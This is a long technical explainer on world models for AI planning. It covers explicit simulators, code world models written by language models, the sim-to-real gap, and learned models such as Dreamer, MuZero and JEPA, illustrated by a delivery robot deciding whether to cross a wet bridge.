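# World models in AI planning: explicit simulators, learned representations and how reliably each chooses actions

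## What it means to choose actions with a world model

In artificial intelligence, a world model is anything that can be used to predict what will follow from a possible action in a given situation. Examples include a physics engine, a neural network that generates the next frame of a video, and a table of probabilities on paper. An agent is any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. It plans with a world model when it predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses by comparing the predictions. The main advantage is that mistakes made in a simulation do no physical damage. A robot can fall off a simulated bridge a thousand times before it tries to cross the real one. But if the simulated bridge is drier than the real one, the robot may learn to choose the wrong actions.

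### The planning loop

A delivery robot reaches a wooden footbridge after rain and can either cross it or take a longer route by road. The *state* is everything that determines what happens next, including the robot's position and speed, the weight of its load and how slippery the boards are. The robot has no direct access to most of this. Its sensors provide an *observation*, in this case a camera image showing some dark, shiny planks. An *action* is anything the robot can do next, from a command to one wheel to a broader choice such as "cross the bridge".

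In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) describes these pieces in notation that much of the field shares. The next state follows a probability distribution p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), called the *transition model*, which depends on the current state sₜ and action aₜ. The observation follows another distribution, p(oₜ | sₜ), because the same slippery plank can look different in different light. The true transition model describes how the world behaves, and a planner has only an approximation of it. Some approximations give the probability of every possible next state, while others return one possible outcome per query, so the planner has to simulate the same crossing many times to estimate how often the robot falls.

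A *rollout* is a sequence of predicted steps, made by feeding each prediction back into the model as the next starting point. The *planning horizon* is how many steps ahead the planner predicts or counts rewards. A long horizon lets the planner detect that a quick start leads to a dead end, but the tenth step of a rollout depends on nine earlier unchecked predictions. The planner ranks predicted outcomes by a *score*, which may be minutes of travel, distance to a goal or expected reward. The task and the designer determine the score, not the transition model, so the same predictions can be used for a robot that must arrive quickly and for one that must carry glass safely.

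With these, the planner proposes some action sequences, say crossing at full speed, crossing at a crawl, and going round. The model produces a rollout for each, and the planner scores the results and picks the best. (Searching among millions of candidates is a large subject of its own.) The robot then carries out only the first part of the chosen plan, perhaps the two metres up to the first plank, takes a new observation and starts over. Engineers call this replanning, or model predictive control. If the wheels slip more on the first plank than the model predicted, the next round of planning takes that into account, and backing off may now score higher.

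Zhu presents this steady feedback as a way to reduce the effects of prediction errors and outside disturbances. It does so as long as the error becomes apparent while the robot can still turn back, but replanning helps little once the robot is in the stream.

### Planners and policies

Many agents act well without using a world model. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action. A thermostat has a policy, and so does a robot whose large network has learned from human demonstrations to turn a camera image and an instruction into motor commands. When it sees the shiny planks, such a robot may take the road because the people who trained it did. It acts quickly because it doesn't compare options first.

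Suppose the task changes, and the robot now carries urgent medicine, so saving a few minutes is worth some risk. A policy trained only on non-urgent deliveries needs new training, while a planner can keep its model and change how it scores outcomes. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, treats this separation between how the world behaves and the agent's goals as a central reason to build a separate model. Zhu adds two weaknesses of policies that learn purely by imitation. Small errors lead them into situations the demonstrators never encountered, where they make more errors. And because the training rewards agreement with the demonstrator, it has no explicit mechanism for producing a policy that does better than the demonstrator did.

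A planner is flexible, but it needs computing time for every decision, and errors in its model can lead it to choose bad actions. A policy that needs no model avoids those errors, so it can be the better choice where an accurate model is hard to get.

The distinction between planning with a world model and following a trained policy is not sharp. A designer can use a world model before the robot is deployed, by generating imagined experience and training a policy on it. The robot then simulates nothing when it acts, though the policy may retain errors it learned from the model. A complete planner also takes in observations and outputs actions, as a policy does, but it compares predicted outcomes to choose those actions.

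### A wet bridge in numbers

Suppose crossing the bridge takes 5 minutes and the detour takes 12. A fall costs as much as 100 minutes of delay, by the time someone has fished the robot out and dried it. If p is the probability of a fall, then

expected cost of crossing = 5 + 100p

The true probability is 0.10, so crossing takes 15 minutes on average and the robot should take the 12-minute detour. If the planner instead uses a model in which the probability is 0.02, crossing appears to take only 7 minutes on average, so the planner sends the robot over the bridge. Its expected *regret*, meaning how much worse the chosen action is than the best one available, is 15 − 12 = 3 minutes.

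The two routes tie when 5 + 100p = 12, which gives p = 0.07. The bridge is better only when p is below that value, so an error in the model matters to this choice only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of 0.07. A model that estimates the fall probability at 0.30 is off by 0.20, but the error does no harm here because the robot takes the detour anyway. The model that estimates 0.02 is off by only 0.08, so ranking the two by prediction error would favor it, even though it sends the robot over the bridge, which is the worse route. Small errors near 0.07 can also do harm. If the true probability is 0.08 and the estimate is 0.06, the robot crosses the bridge and the regret is 1.

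An overly pessimistic model can also lead to a worse choice. Once the boards have dried and the true probability has dropped to 0.01, crossing has a cost of 6. The model that still uses 0.30 sends the robot round by road, for a regret of 6, twice the regret from the overly optimistic model on the wet day.

The line also depends on how outcomes are scored. If a fall cost 50 instead of 100, the tie would come at 0.14, crossing the wet bridge would cost 10, and the model with 0.02 would lead to the right choice despite its error. So it makes little sense to call a model accurate enough without naming the decision it will be used for. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, defines a world model's value by the quality of the decisions it enables.

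The mistake is also hard to notice from experience. Nine in ten wet crossings end without a fall, and each of those brings the robot home 7 minutes sooner than the detour would have. If the crossings are independent, the chance of ten in a row without a fall is about 35%. So the planner with the wrong model may well look better for a while.

### Three places to keep the knowledge

That wrong 0.02 could have got into the robot in several ways, and what anyone can do about it depends on which.

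In an *explicit simulator*, people write the transition rules as equations, symbols or code that a person can read and change. For example, if an engineer entered the friction of dry wood where it doesn't apply, someone who thinks to check can find that line and correct it. Omissions are harder to find because there is no line to read.

A *learned world model* is a separate trained network that predicts the result of an action. It may output a future observation, such as a camera image, or a value, such as expected reward. It may also output a *latent state* or *embedding*, a list of numbers that a network computes to represent an observation or a history of observations. If a network is trained on bridge crossings recorded only during a dry summer, it may wrongly predict that crossing is just as safe when the planks are wet. No single weight contains this mistake, but a tester can give the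 network a wet bridge and the action "cross", check the prediction, and collect more data if it is bad.

An *implicit world model* is knowledge of consequences held in the agent's own weights, with no separate part that can be queried for a prediction. With only an implicit model, the robot rolls toward the bridge without first producing a separate prediction. Something in its network may amount to a low estimate of the danger, but finding it takes experiments on the robot's behaviour or the network's internals. Calling this a world model stretches the definition a little because it can't be queried directly, but there is a theoretical case for doing so. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a proof that any sufficiently capable and general goal-directed agent must have learned a model of its environment, encoded in its activations.

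Large language models do not fit neatly into one of these categories. The same model is a policy when prompted for the next action and a learned world model when a planner uses it to predict an action's likely result. Researchers disagree about whether it also contains an implicit world model. A 2026 explainer in Mint quoted Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in 2023 that training a large language model amounts to "learning a world model". The article also gave the opposing view of the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark", able to describe the world without a grounded understanding of it.

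### Where the idea came from, and why the words clash

The psychologist Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and react to situations before they arise. Craik gave the example of an engineer, who can design a bridge in thought instead of building each version and sending a train over it, but warned that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere. Early AI planners used hand-written models. *Business World Model* (2026) traces these to Fikes and Nilsson, who in 1971 described each action by its preconditions and effects and treated planning as a search through the resulting changes of state. By 1990 researchers were trying to learn the model instead. According to *Business World Model*, Schmidhuber that year used recurrent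 neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step, to model an environment for planning. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented Dyna, an agent that works alternately on the world and on a learned model of it, and showed it planning routes in a navigation task while still learning the model. Ha and Schmidhuber popularized the term "world model" in 2018. According to Oh, their system used one network to compress each observation into a latent state and another to predict the next latent state, and a small controller could then learn from rollouts generated by the second network.

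Since then the label has spread to systems with little in common, and the survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition. Some video generators are called world models although they do not represent actions, which limits their use for planning. A network that continues a video of a robot near a bridge predicts some blend of what robots in its training videos tended to do. A planner cannot use it to predict the results of crossing and of going round separately, so it cannot compare the two. *World Models* proposes to reserve "predictive world models" for systems that forecast future states conditioned on actions, and to call systems that generate realistic video "generative world simulators". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) instead distinguishes people who want a model mainly to understand the world from those who want it mainly to predict. It favours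 understanding and treats prediction as a means to it.

The most confusing term is "explicit", because researchers use it in conflicting ways. Oh applies it to any separate transition model that an agent has learned and can query, and keeps "implicit" for predictive structure within representations or policies. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism*, use "explicit" for simulators that people write by hand and "implicit" for models that networks learn. Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a latent transition network and roll it forward, is one of Oh's main examples of an explicit world model, but it would be implicit by Chen and colleagues' definition. In the terms set out above, Dreamer has a learned world model, and "explicit simulator" always means a simulator whose rules a person can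 read.

The term "planner" is also used inconsistently. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from Li's company World Labs, sorts world models by their output. Renderers produce pixels for people to view, simulators produce a faithful representation of the state, and planners produce actions. This is useful for sorting products, but it counts the planner as a kind of world model, whereas most engineers would say that the planner uses one. The simulator category includes both hand-written physics engines and learned systems, so you can't tell from the label whether a simulator's rules are readable. The planner category includes vision-language-action models, which are networks that take in images and instructions and output robot commands. Such a network is a policy unless it also predicts and compares outcomes.

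## Writing the model down: physics engines, symbolic rules and programs

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the rules in explicit simulators. Language models now write simulators too, sometimes for a few cents, but a simulator still covers only what its author included.

### From one state to the next

Suppose the delivery robot locks its wheels on the planks while rolling at 2 metres per second. A physics engine adds up the forces on the robot, here mostly friction, and divides by its mass to get its acceleration. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, a plausible value for rubber on dry wood, the robot slows by about 5.9 metres per second every second. The engine moves time forward by a small step, say a hundredth of a second. The speed drops to 1.94 metres per second, the robot advances just under 2 centimetres, and the engine repeats the calculation from the new speed and position.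 After about 34 steps the robot stops, roughly a third of a metre from where its wheels locked.

Contact is harder to simulate because wheels and planks can't pass through each other, and the force that keeps one wheel out of the wood changes the load on the others. The engine therefore has to solve for all the contact forces together. The documentation of MuJoCo, an engine common in robotics research, notes that the usual formulation of frictional contact is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. MuJoCo solves an easier problem, in which bodies may press slightly into each other, so its simulation is approximate even when every parameter is right. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes the same approach. The engine gathers all contacts and joint limits into one system, solves it once per step, and accepts small violations of these constraints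 to stay stable at large time steps.

A symbolic planner has no forces or time steps. Its state is a list of facts, and each action has preconditions and effects. Here is a complete action for a robot hand that stacks blocks:

```
pick-up(x)
  requires:  x is on the table; nothing is on x; the hand is empty
  removes:   x is on the table; nothing is on x; the hand is empty
  adds:      the hand holds x
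```

Suppose B and C are on the table, A is on B, and the hand is empty. The planner can apply pick-up(C) because all three requirements hold. The action deletes three facts and adds "the hand holds C". The planner can't apply pick-up(B) because A is on top of B. The model assumes that anything an action doesn't mention stays the same, which is convenient but can be wrong. If a fourth block were leaning on C, the model would leave that block in place after C was lifted, although it would probably fall.

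Programs can learn such actions from records of the state before and after each one. The facts that changed give the effects. Preconditions are harder to learn, because a list of successes doesn't show which facts were necessary. If every recorded pick-up happened with the lights on, a cautious learner keeps "the lights are on" as a requirement until it has a record of a success in the dark. Its plans will work as long as actions always have the same effects, but it will reject some plans that would have worked.

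Games are the easiest case because their rules completely specify how the game can change. A chess program that moves a bishop and removes the captured knight computes the next position exactly. Dice and shuffled cards add chance, but with known probabilities.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can predict the next state itself, or it can write a program that does. In the second case, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model as the author and the world model as the code together with whatever executes it.

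Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five games. The model wrote a Python program with functions for the legal moves, the next state, what each player can observe, the reward and the end of the game. The researchers' software turned the recorded moves into unit tests, which automatically compare the program's output with the records. Whenever a test failed, the software sent the error message back to the model, which revised the code. This repeated until every test passed or the model had been called 500 times.

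In five of the ten games, players can see the full state of the game. For those five, the finished programs predicted at least 99.9% of new transitions correctly, after 2 to 17 calls on average. The method failed on gin rummy, which has hidden cards and scoring in many stages. After 500 calls, the program was still wrong on more than a fifth of new transitions.

The agent chose each move by using the program to simulate 1,000 continuations. It beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games. But Gemini forfeited all 200 of its backgammon games, and 189 of 200 games of a newly invented chess variant, because it failed to produce a legal move. The arena didn't list the legal moves, so these results mostly measure knowledge of the rules. At Connect Four, only 3 of Gemini's 200 losses were forfeits, and the agent won the rest through lookahead.

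A stricter test is to have an agent that plans with the written program play against one that uses the same kind of search on the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two as similarly good in the games without hidden information, and at tic-tac-toe every game was a draw. But at backgammon the agent with the written program lost 92% of games when it moved first and 93% when it moved second, even though the program's accuracy was 99.9%.

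*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares planning with generated code and planning with a language model that predicts each state, using a small planning task. Looking three moves ahead through generated code took 0.03 seconds and scored 7.5, the same as looking ahead through the true rules. Looking two moves ahead with the language model took 86 seconds and scored 0.0. A rule of thumb with no model scored 5.0, and random play scored 3.8. The language model's score was partly due to replies the planner couldn't parse, so it doesn't reflect bad predictions alone.

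Lehrach and colleagues supplied the rules in words, but the agent gets no rules in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. It has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is, and every action it takes to find out counts against its score. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) instructed a coding agent to keep a Python model of the game and to replay its past moves through the model after every change. A helper program carries out a plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the real screen differs from the predicted one. With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games.

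Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of this design on the same games to find out which parts mattered. The first version kept only a written description of the game. The second had to maintain a program, the third also had to simplify that program regularly, and the fourth had to do both and make the program reproduce every recorded screen exactly. The scores combine levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to people playing for the first time.

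| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replay-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Simply requiring a program lowered the score in three of four settings. The replay-checked version scored highest in all four, but used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many weighted tokens as the text version. It also came with ready-made templates, so its lead can't be attributed to the checking alone, and with one run per game, a gap of a point or two means little. The text version could still write throwaway scripts. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay-checked version completed all 183 levels in fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline. At the highest effort,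 the text version also completed them all. A strong enough agent can therefore complete these games without a permanent simulator, though having one helps.

### What readable rules are good for

An engineer can correct the friction from 0.6 to 0.2 for wet planks and rerun every plan without new data or training. They can also write a unit test for a case that has never occurred, such as a robot with an empty battery halfway across. What-if questions have exact answers, at least about the simulator. If two runs start from the same state and differ only in the load, any difference in the outcome comes from the load.

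Readable rules can also help an agent that doesn't run a simulation when it acts. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent read the source code of simulated tasks and write a policy directly, then compared it with the same agent without the source. Across 16 tasks, access to the source raised the average score in eight, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. One of the ties was FourRooms, a maze that both agents always solved. Its code shows that each inner wall has exactly one opening, so an agent that has read it doesn't need to look for a second. The agent with the source needed 28.4 moves on average, compared with 34.4 for the agent without it.

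The gain was much larger, from 41 to 96, in a simulated kitchen where the agent had only old recordings to learn from, few of them successful. The approach did poorly on precise movement. In simulated walking and running, policies written this way averaged 60, while the best conventional method, trained on the same recordings, reached 81. Access to the equations of motion was evidently not enough to produce good control. In all of these tasks, the source code defined the actual environment, so the results don't show how well the approach works when the simulator is wrong.

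### The gap between simulation and reality

With a friction of 0.2, the braking robot slides 1.02 metres instead of 0.34. If the planks end half a metre ahead, a planner that uses the friction value for dry planks brakes the robot too late. Engineers call such differences between simulated and real behaviour the simulation-to-reality (sim-to-real) gap.

The most direct remedy is to fit the parameters to data. If the robot brakes on the wet planks from a speed v and slides a measured distance d, the friction coefficient is v²/(2gd), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A speed of 2 metres per second and a distance of 1.02 metres give a coefficient of 0.2. When there are many unknown parameters, a program tries many combinations and keeps the one whose simulated motion is closest to the recorded motion.

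A good fit can hide a measurement error. If the speedometer reads 2 metres per second when the robot is moving at 2.2, the robot slides 1.23 metres and the fitted friction is about 0.17 instead of 0.2. The simulator reproduces the braking test but wrongly predicts that the robot will slide on some slopes where it can hold still.

Fitting also can't supply a missing rule. The effect of a missing rule is easiest to measure in a game, where the true rules are known. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) used a chess-like game on a five-by-five board with an added tiebreak, which gives the win to the side with more pieces if neither side has won by the move limit. The tiebreak decides about 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. The probability that it never decides a game in a test of 40 random games is therefore (1 − 0.025)⁴⁰,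 or about 36%, and a program without the rule can then pass every check.

Aguilar Martín had a language model write the game from a rulebook that omitted the tiebreak. Nine of 20 programs passed the test, but in play against a planner with the true rules, those nine scored 15 percentage points below an even match. With the complete rulebook, all 20 passed and the shortfall was about 2 points. Adding examples of the tiebreak in action did not eliminate the shortfall, because the language models translated the rules they were given and never inferred the missing one. The result covers only one game and one family of models, but it suggests working on the specification before collecting more data. *Mind-Studio* (2026) picks out the rare transitions that reveal a rule before a language model writes the simulator, which can help only if the rule has come up in the recordings.

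When designers can't measure a parameter, they can use domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many versions of the simulator with different values for that parameter. Friction, for example, might be drawn at random from 0.1 to 0.7 each time. A policy that works across that range has a fair chance of working on the real surface, but it may be overly cautious. If a robot needs two metres to stop at a friction of 0.1, a policy with no information about the current surface has to leave two metres everywhere. A policy that keeps data from the last time the robot braked can leave less room when the surface has more grip. In both cases, training covers only the variations the designers chose to include.

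Soft objects are the hardest to model with written physics, because a cable can bend anywhere along its length and so can't be described by a position and an orientation, as a box can. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* describes an engine with one solver for cables and cloth, another for loose ground, and two more for rigid bodies. NVIDIA reports that one of the rigid-body solvers gives speed-ups of 252 times for walking and 475 times for manipulation, but a fast simulation can still have the wrong friction. In ArtiSynth, a simulator for biomechanics, the main bottleneck is usually the finite-element models, which divide a soft body into many small pieces.

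Someone also has to describe every object. Board games now require almost none of this work, and Aguilar Martín's whole study used about $2 of language-model calls. But no set of rules specifies the mass and friction of a kitchen drawer, so they have to be measured. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes an attempt to automate this work by rebuilding real scenes as simulations. The system records the robot, its sensors, the objects and some demonstrations, then reconstructs the task and varies its clutter, lighting, physics and camera positions. In one demonstration, a two-armed robot and its simulated copy pack a box using the same actions without feedback, and the objects move in nearly the same way in both.

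World Labs also claims that policies trained entirely in these simulations work on several real robots, and that the simulations predict which policies will do better on hardware. These are a company's claims about its own product. Predicting which policy is better is easier than predicting how often each will fail, and someone deciding whether to deploy a robot needs to know the failure rate.

### Written rules, a learned correction, or neither

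If a simulator still makes errors after fitting and rebuilding, its builder can keep the written rules and train a network to correct those errors. The predicted next state is then the simulator's output plus the network's correction. This network has less to learn than one trained without a simulator, because the engine already accounts for gravity and geometry.

A builder who knows which term in the simulator is wrong should correct that term rather than add a correction to the output. Suppose the simulator still uses dry friction, and a network has learned from stops at 2 metres per second to add the missing 0.68 metres. At 3 metres per second the simulator predicts 0.76 metres and the correction raises that to 1.44, but the real robot slides 2.29. Changing the friction in the equation gives the right distance at both speeds. A network could estimate that friction from the camera image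 while the engine computes the mechanics. Correcting the output is for errors nobody can locate, and such a correction should be trusted only near the speeds, loads and surfaces in its training data.

Written rules are often enough. They are enough for a board game, a timetable or a warehouse grid, because people made the rules and can list them all. They are also enough for a physical system if the remaining error is too small to change the choice of action. For example, if a robot is five metres from an edge, whether it slides 0.34 or 1.02 metres doesn't affect which action it should choose.

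In some tasks, the learned correction is regularly larger than the rules' prediction. The written rules are then mostly a hindrance, and a builder with enough recordings is better off learning the whole model. The same applies when nobody can supply the state that the rules need as input. An engineer can write equations for the cloth in a crumpled towel, but a simulation has to start from the position of every fold, including those no camera can see.

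## Learning the model: predicted observations, latent states and values

A learned world model can start from a camera image of the towel, so nobody has to enter the position of every fold. The builder collects recordings of observations, actions and what followed, and training adjusts a network's weights until its predictions come close to the recordings. The builder still has to choose whether the network predicts the next image, a compact state with enough information to reconstruct the image, the reward, or an embedding of the next image. That choice determines the training loss, the number that training minimizes, and therefore which facts the model can leave out without increasing it. The delivery robot needs its model to keep the faint sheen on the wet planks.

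### Predicting the next image

An action-conditioned video model takes recent frames and a proposed action and generates the frames that would follow. *Representation World Model* (2026) gives Google's Genie and NVIDIA's Cosmos as examples. Most recent video models use diffusion. During training, software adds random noise to the true next frame, and the network has to estimate that noise:

loss = ‖ noise − estimate(noisy next frame, earlier frames, action) ‖²

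To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over several steps. Different starting noise gives different futures.

This loss covers everything visible, roughly in proportion to its area. If moving leaves fill 30% of the image and the sheen on the planks fills 1%, the same error per pixel adds thirty times as much to the loss for the leaves as for the sheen. The model can ignore only what is invisible, such as the weight of the load, and only if it doesn't affect how later frames look.

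A planner then needs a way to score the predicted images. It can measure how closely the last frame matches a photograph of the goal, or use a vision-language model to check whether the robot in the video has reached the goal. Some robot systems instead start by generating a video of the task succeeding, then use a second network to infer which actions would produce it.

In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, a roboticist writing as animajumdar (2026) reports that all video models for robotics make the same errors: objects duplicate, appear from nowhere, vanish, or change shape after something has hidden them. Quality also drops after 20 to 30 seconds at most. According to *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), it is unclear whether realistic-looking video models capture physical laws well enough to help with planning.

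Generating images also takes a lot of computation. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, describe planners that try hundreds or thousands of action sequences of up to 20 steps each. A thousand sequences of 10 steps require 10,000 predictions per decision. A model that generates 20 frames a second, one after another, would need over eight minutes. Parallel hardware shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. *Business World Model* says Google's Project Genie is not a world model because it doesn't explicitly support reasoning and planning. That seems too strict, since a planner can use any model that accepts an action and returns a prediction, if it has enough time and computing power to run the model as often as it needs.

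### A latent state that can redraw the image

A planner has no need to look at every candidate future. PlaNet (2019) and its successors, the Dreamer family, compress each image into a latent state and roll the latent states forward. They turn them back into images only during training, or when a person wants to look. Oh describes a memory, an encoder, a dynamics model and a decoder, and Dreamer adds a reward predictor. With o for the observation, a for the action and ~ for "drawn at random from", the parts are:

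```
memory     hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
encoder    zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)
dynamics   ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
decoder    ôₜ ~ p(ôₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
reward     r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
```

The memory h is a recurrent network's running summary of the past, so the state can still include information about a puddle that left the camera's view ten steps ago. The encoder computes z from the new image, while the dynamics model predicts z without seeing that image. A rollout has no images to encode, so the model uses its prediction ẑ in place of z, updates the memory, and repeats.

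In its basic form, the loss at each step is

loss = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + β · KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ]

The image term is small when the decoder can reconstruct the actual image, and the reward term is small when the latent state predicts the actual reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the dynamics model's prediction is from the encoder's estimate based on the image, and β weights this term. Suppose one value of z stands for wet planks, and the encoder gives it a probability of 1. If the dynamics model gave that value a probability of 0.8, the divergence is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If it gave 0.1, the divergence is 2.3. Training can reduce this term by improving the prediction or by making the encoder keep less of what is hard to predict. With a large β, the encoder drops unpredictable details even though the reconstructed image gets worse.

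Such a model can therefore lose the sheen with little increase in error, since the planks come out only slightly too matt and the rest of the image is fine. The reward term can prevent this if the recordings include falls on shiny planks, each with a penalty, because a state without the sheen then predicts the reward badly. If the robot has never fallen, the recordings can't provide this correction. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the opposite problem as a big disadvantage of predicting whole observations: they may contain distracting variables that are irrelevant to the task.

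PlaNet scores a candidate plan by adding up the predicted rewards along its rollout, while Dreamer uses its rollouts to train a policy. Dreamer 4 (2025), the newest model in this family, replaces the recurrent model with a transformer. It compresses video frames into tokens, and the transformer predicts the next tokens by removing noise, much as a video generator does. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) lists Dreamer 4 with Genie among the generative models.

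### Predicting only reward, value and policy

MuZero, a DeepMind system for board games and Atari, has no decoder. It turns the current position into a latent state and rolls that state forward through several imagined moves. After each move it predicts the reward, the *value* (the total reward still to come) and a policy (how likely a good search would be to pick each next move). In simplified form:

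loss = Σₖ [ (reward − predicted reward)² + (value − predicted value)² + mismatch(search's policy, predicted policy) ]

The sum runs over the imagined moves. The target rewards come from recorded games, the target values from how those games continued, and the target policies from MuZero's own earlier searches. No term compares a predicted latent state with a real future position, so the model doesn't have to represent anything that doesn't affect these three quantities. The planner scores a line of play by adding its predicted rewards to the predicted value of the state where it stops. *World Models* credits MuZero with superhuman results without access to the rules. MuZero's model is a learned world model because a planner queries it at every step, although *World Models* calls it implicit.

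The theory behind this is the *value equivalence principle* of Grimm and colleagues (2020). Take a set of policies and a set of functions v, each of which assigns a number to every state. A model is value equivalent to the world for those sets if, for every policy π, every function v and every state s, the quantity

Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

is the same whether the rewards r and transition probabilities p come from the model or from the world. Here γ is a discount, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In other words, the model has to get the expected worth of the next state right, and it may be wrong about which state that is.

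Suppose the robot can end up in one of two states on the far bank, at the north gate or at the south gate. On a dry day the bridge takes 5 minutes and leads to the north gate, and the road takes 12 minutes and leads to the south gate. The delivery desk is 4 minutes from either gate. A model that swaps the gates still predicts 5 + 4 = 9 minutes by the bridge and 12 + 4 = 16 by the road. Both totals are correct, so the robot still correctly chooses the bridge, even though the model predicts the wrong gate for each route.

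Now the desk moves to the south gate, 10 minutes from the north one. The bridge takes 5 + 10 = 15 minutes and the road 12 + 0 = 12, so the robot should take the road. A planner that uses the new distances with the old transitions predicts 5 minutes by the bridge and 22 by the road, so it sends the robot over the bridge, for a regret of 3 minutes.

If p is the probability of arriving at the north gate, the expected remaining time is p × (time from north) + (1 − p) × (time from south). Any p gives the right answer if the two times are equal, but only the true p does if they differ. With only two possible arrival points, one goal with unequal times therefore forces the model to be accurate. With a hundred, many wrong models can still give the right expected time for one goal. Grimm and colleagues showed that fewer models remain value-equivalent as policies and functions are added to the sets.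 A builder who knows the task and expects it to stay the same can therefore use a value-equivalent model safely, but a builder who wants to change the goal later would, by using one, give up the main advantage that a planner has over a policy.

Rewards can also be too rare to train a network well. TD-MPC, a related family of methods for continuous control, therefore also trains its model to predict the next latent state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* cites TD-MPC as evidence that planning can work in a latent space shaped by the task, without a decoder.

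### Predicting embeddings

If the reward isn't known during training, the model can still learn to predict an embedding of the next image. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, does this with an encoder E and a predictor P:

zₜ = E(oₜ)  ẑₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ, aₜ)  loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

The user gives the goal as an image, such as a photograph taken from the far bank. The planner encodes the image, predicts the sequence of embeddings each candidate plan would produce, and scores the plan by the squared distance between the last predicted embedding and the goal's embedding. No one has to define a reward, and the model doesn't have to predict details that the encoder leaves out.

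The main systems differ in where they get the encoder. DINO-WM uses DINOv2, a network that already learned general visual features from 142 million images, and trains only the predictor. According to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC uses an encoder trained on more than a million hours of video, then learns the effects of actions from only about 62 hours of robot data. LeWorldModel, built by Maes and colleagues, learns its own encoder from the task's recordings. It has 15 million weights, trains in a few hours on one graphics processor, and represents each image with 192 numbers.

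Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, varied the parts of such a system one at a time. They found that encoders from the DINO family worked better than video encoders, and attributed the difference to sharper boundaries between objects. When a cup moves, for example, only the few numbers that describe its part of the image change. Predictors with two past frames did far better than those with one, because speed can't be inferred from a single frame. Training the predictor on its own rollouts helped up to two steps in simulated tasks and up to six on recordings of a real arm. Larger networks helped only on the real recordings. JEPA-WM, the system they built from these findings, reached 79% success at steering around a wall and 70% at pushing a block into place, compared with 64% and 66% for DINO-WM.

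Terver and colleagues also point out a weakness of the squared-error loss. When an action can lead to several outcomes, the loss is smallest if the predictor outputs their average. On the wet bridge, nine crossings in ten end at the goal and one ends in the stream. If the squared distance between those two embeddings is D, the average of the ten outcomes has a score of 0.01 × D, while the real crossings have a mean score of 0.10 × D. The planner therefore underestimates the mean score tenfold. If a safer route reliably ends just short of the goal, with a score of 0.05 × D, the planner wrongly chooses the bridge. A model that samples separate futures, as video generators and Dreamer do, avoids this problem if the planner draws enough samples to include some falls.

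### How embeddings collapse

The embedding loss allows *representation collapse*, in which the encoder turns every image into the same list of numbers and the predictor always outputs that list. Every prediction is then exactly right and the loss is zero. Xing and colleagues prove that no other solution can have a lower loss. A collapsed model is useless for planning because it predicts that every plan ends at distance zero from every goal.

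DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and JEPA-WM keep the embeddings from all becoming alike by freezing the encoder, so training can't change them. But the planner can then use only the information that the encoder's original training kept. If the frozen features barely register wet wood, training on a million recorded crossings won't change those features.

An encoder trained along with the predictor needs another safeguard. One common method takes the target embeddings from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and stops the training signal from passing through that copy. This works in practice, although Maes and colleagues note that the theory behind it is limited. PLDM, an earlier system, adds terms to the loss that keep the embeddings varied and their components uncorrelated. Its loss has seven terms in total, which makes training unstable and hard to tune.

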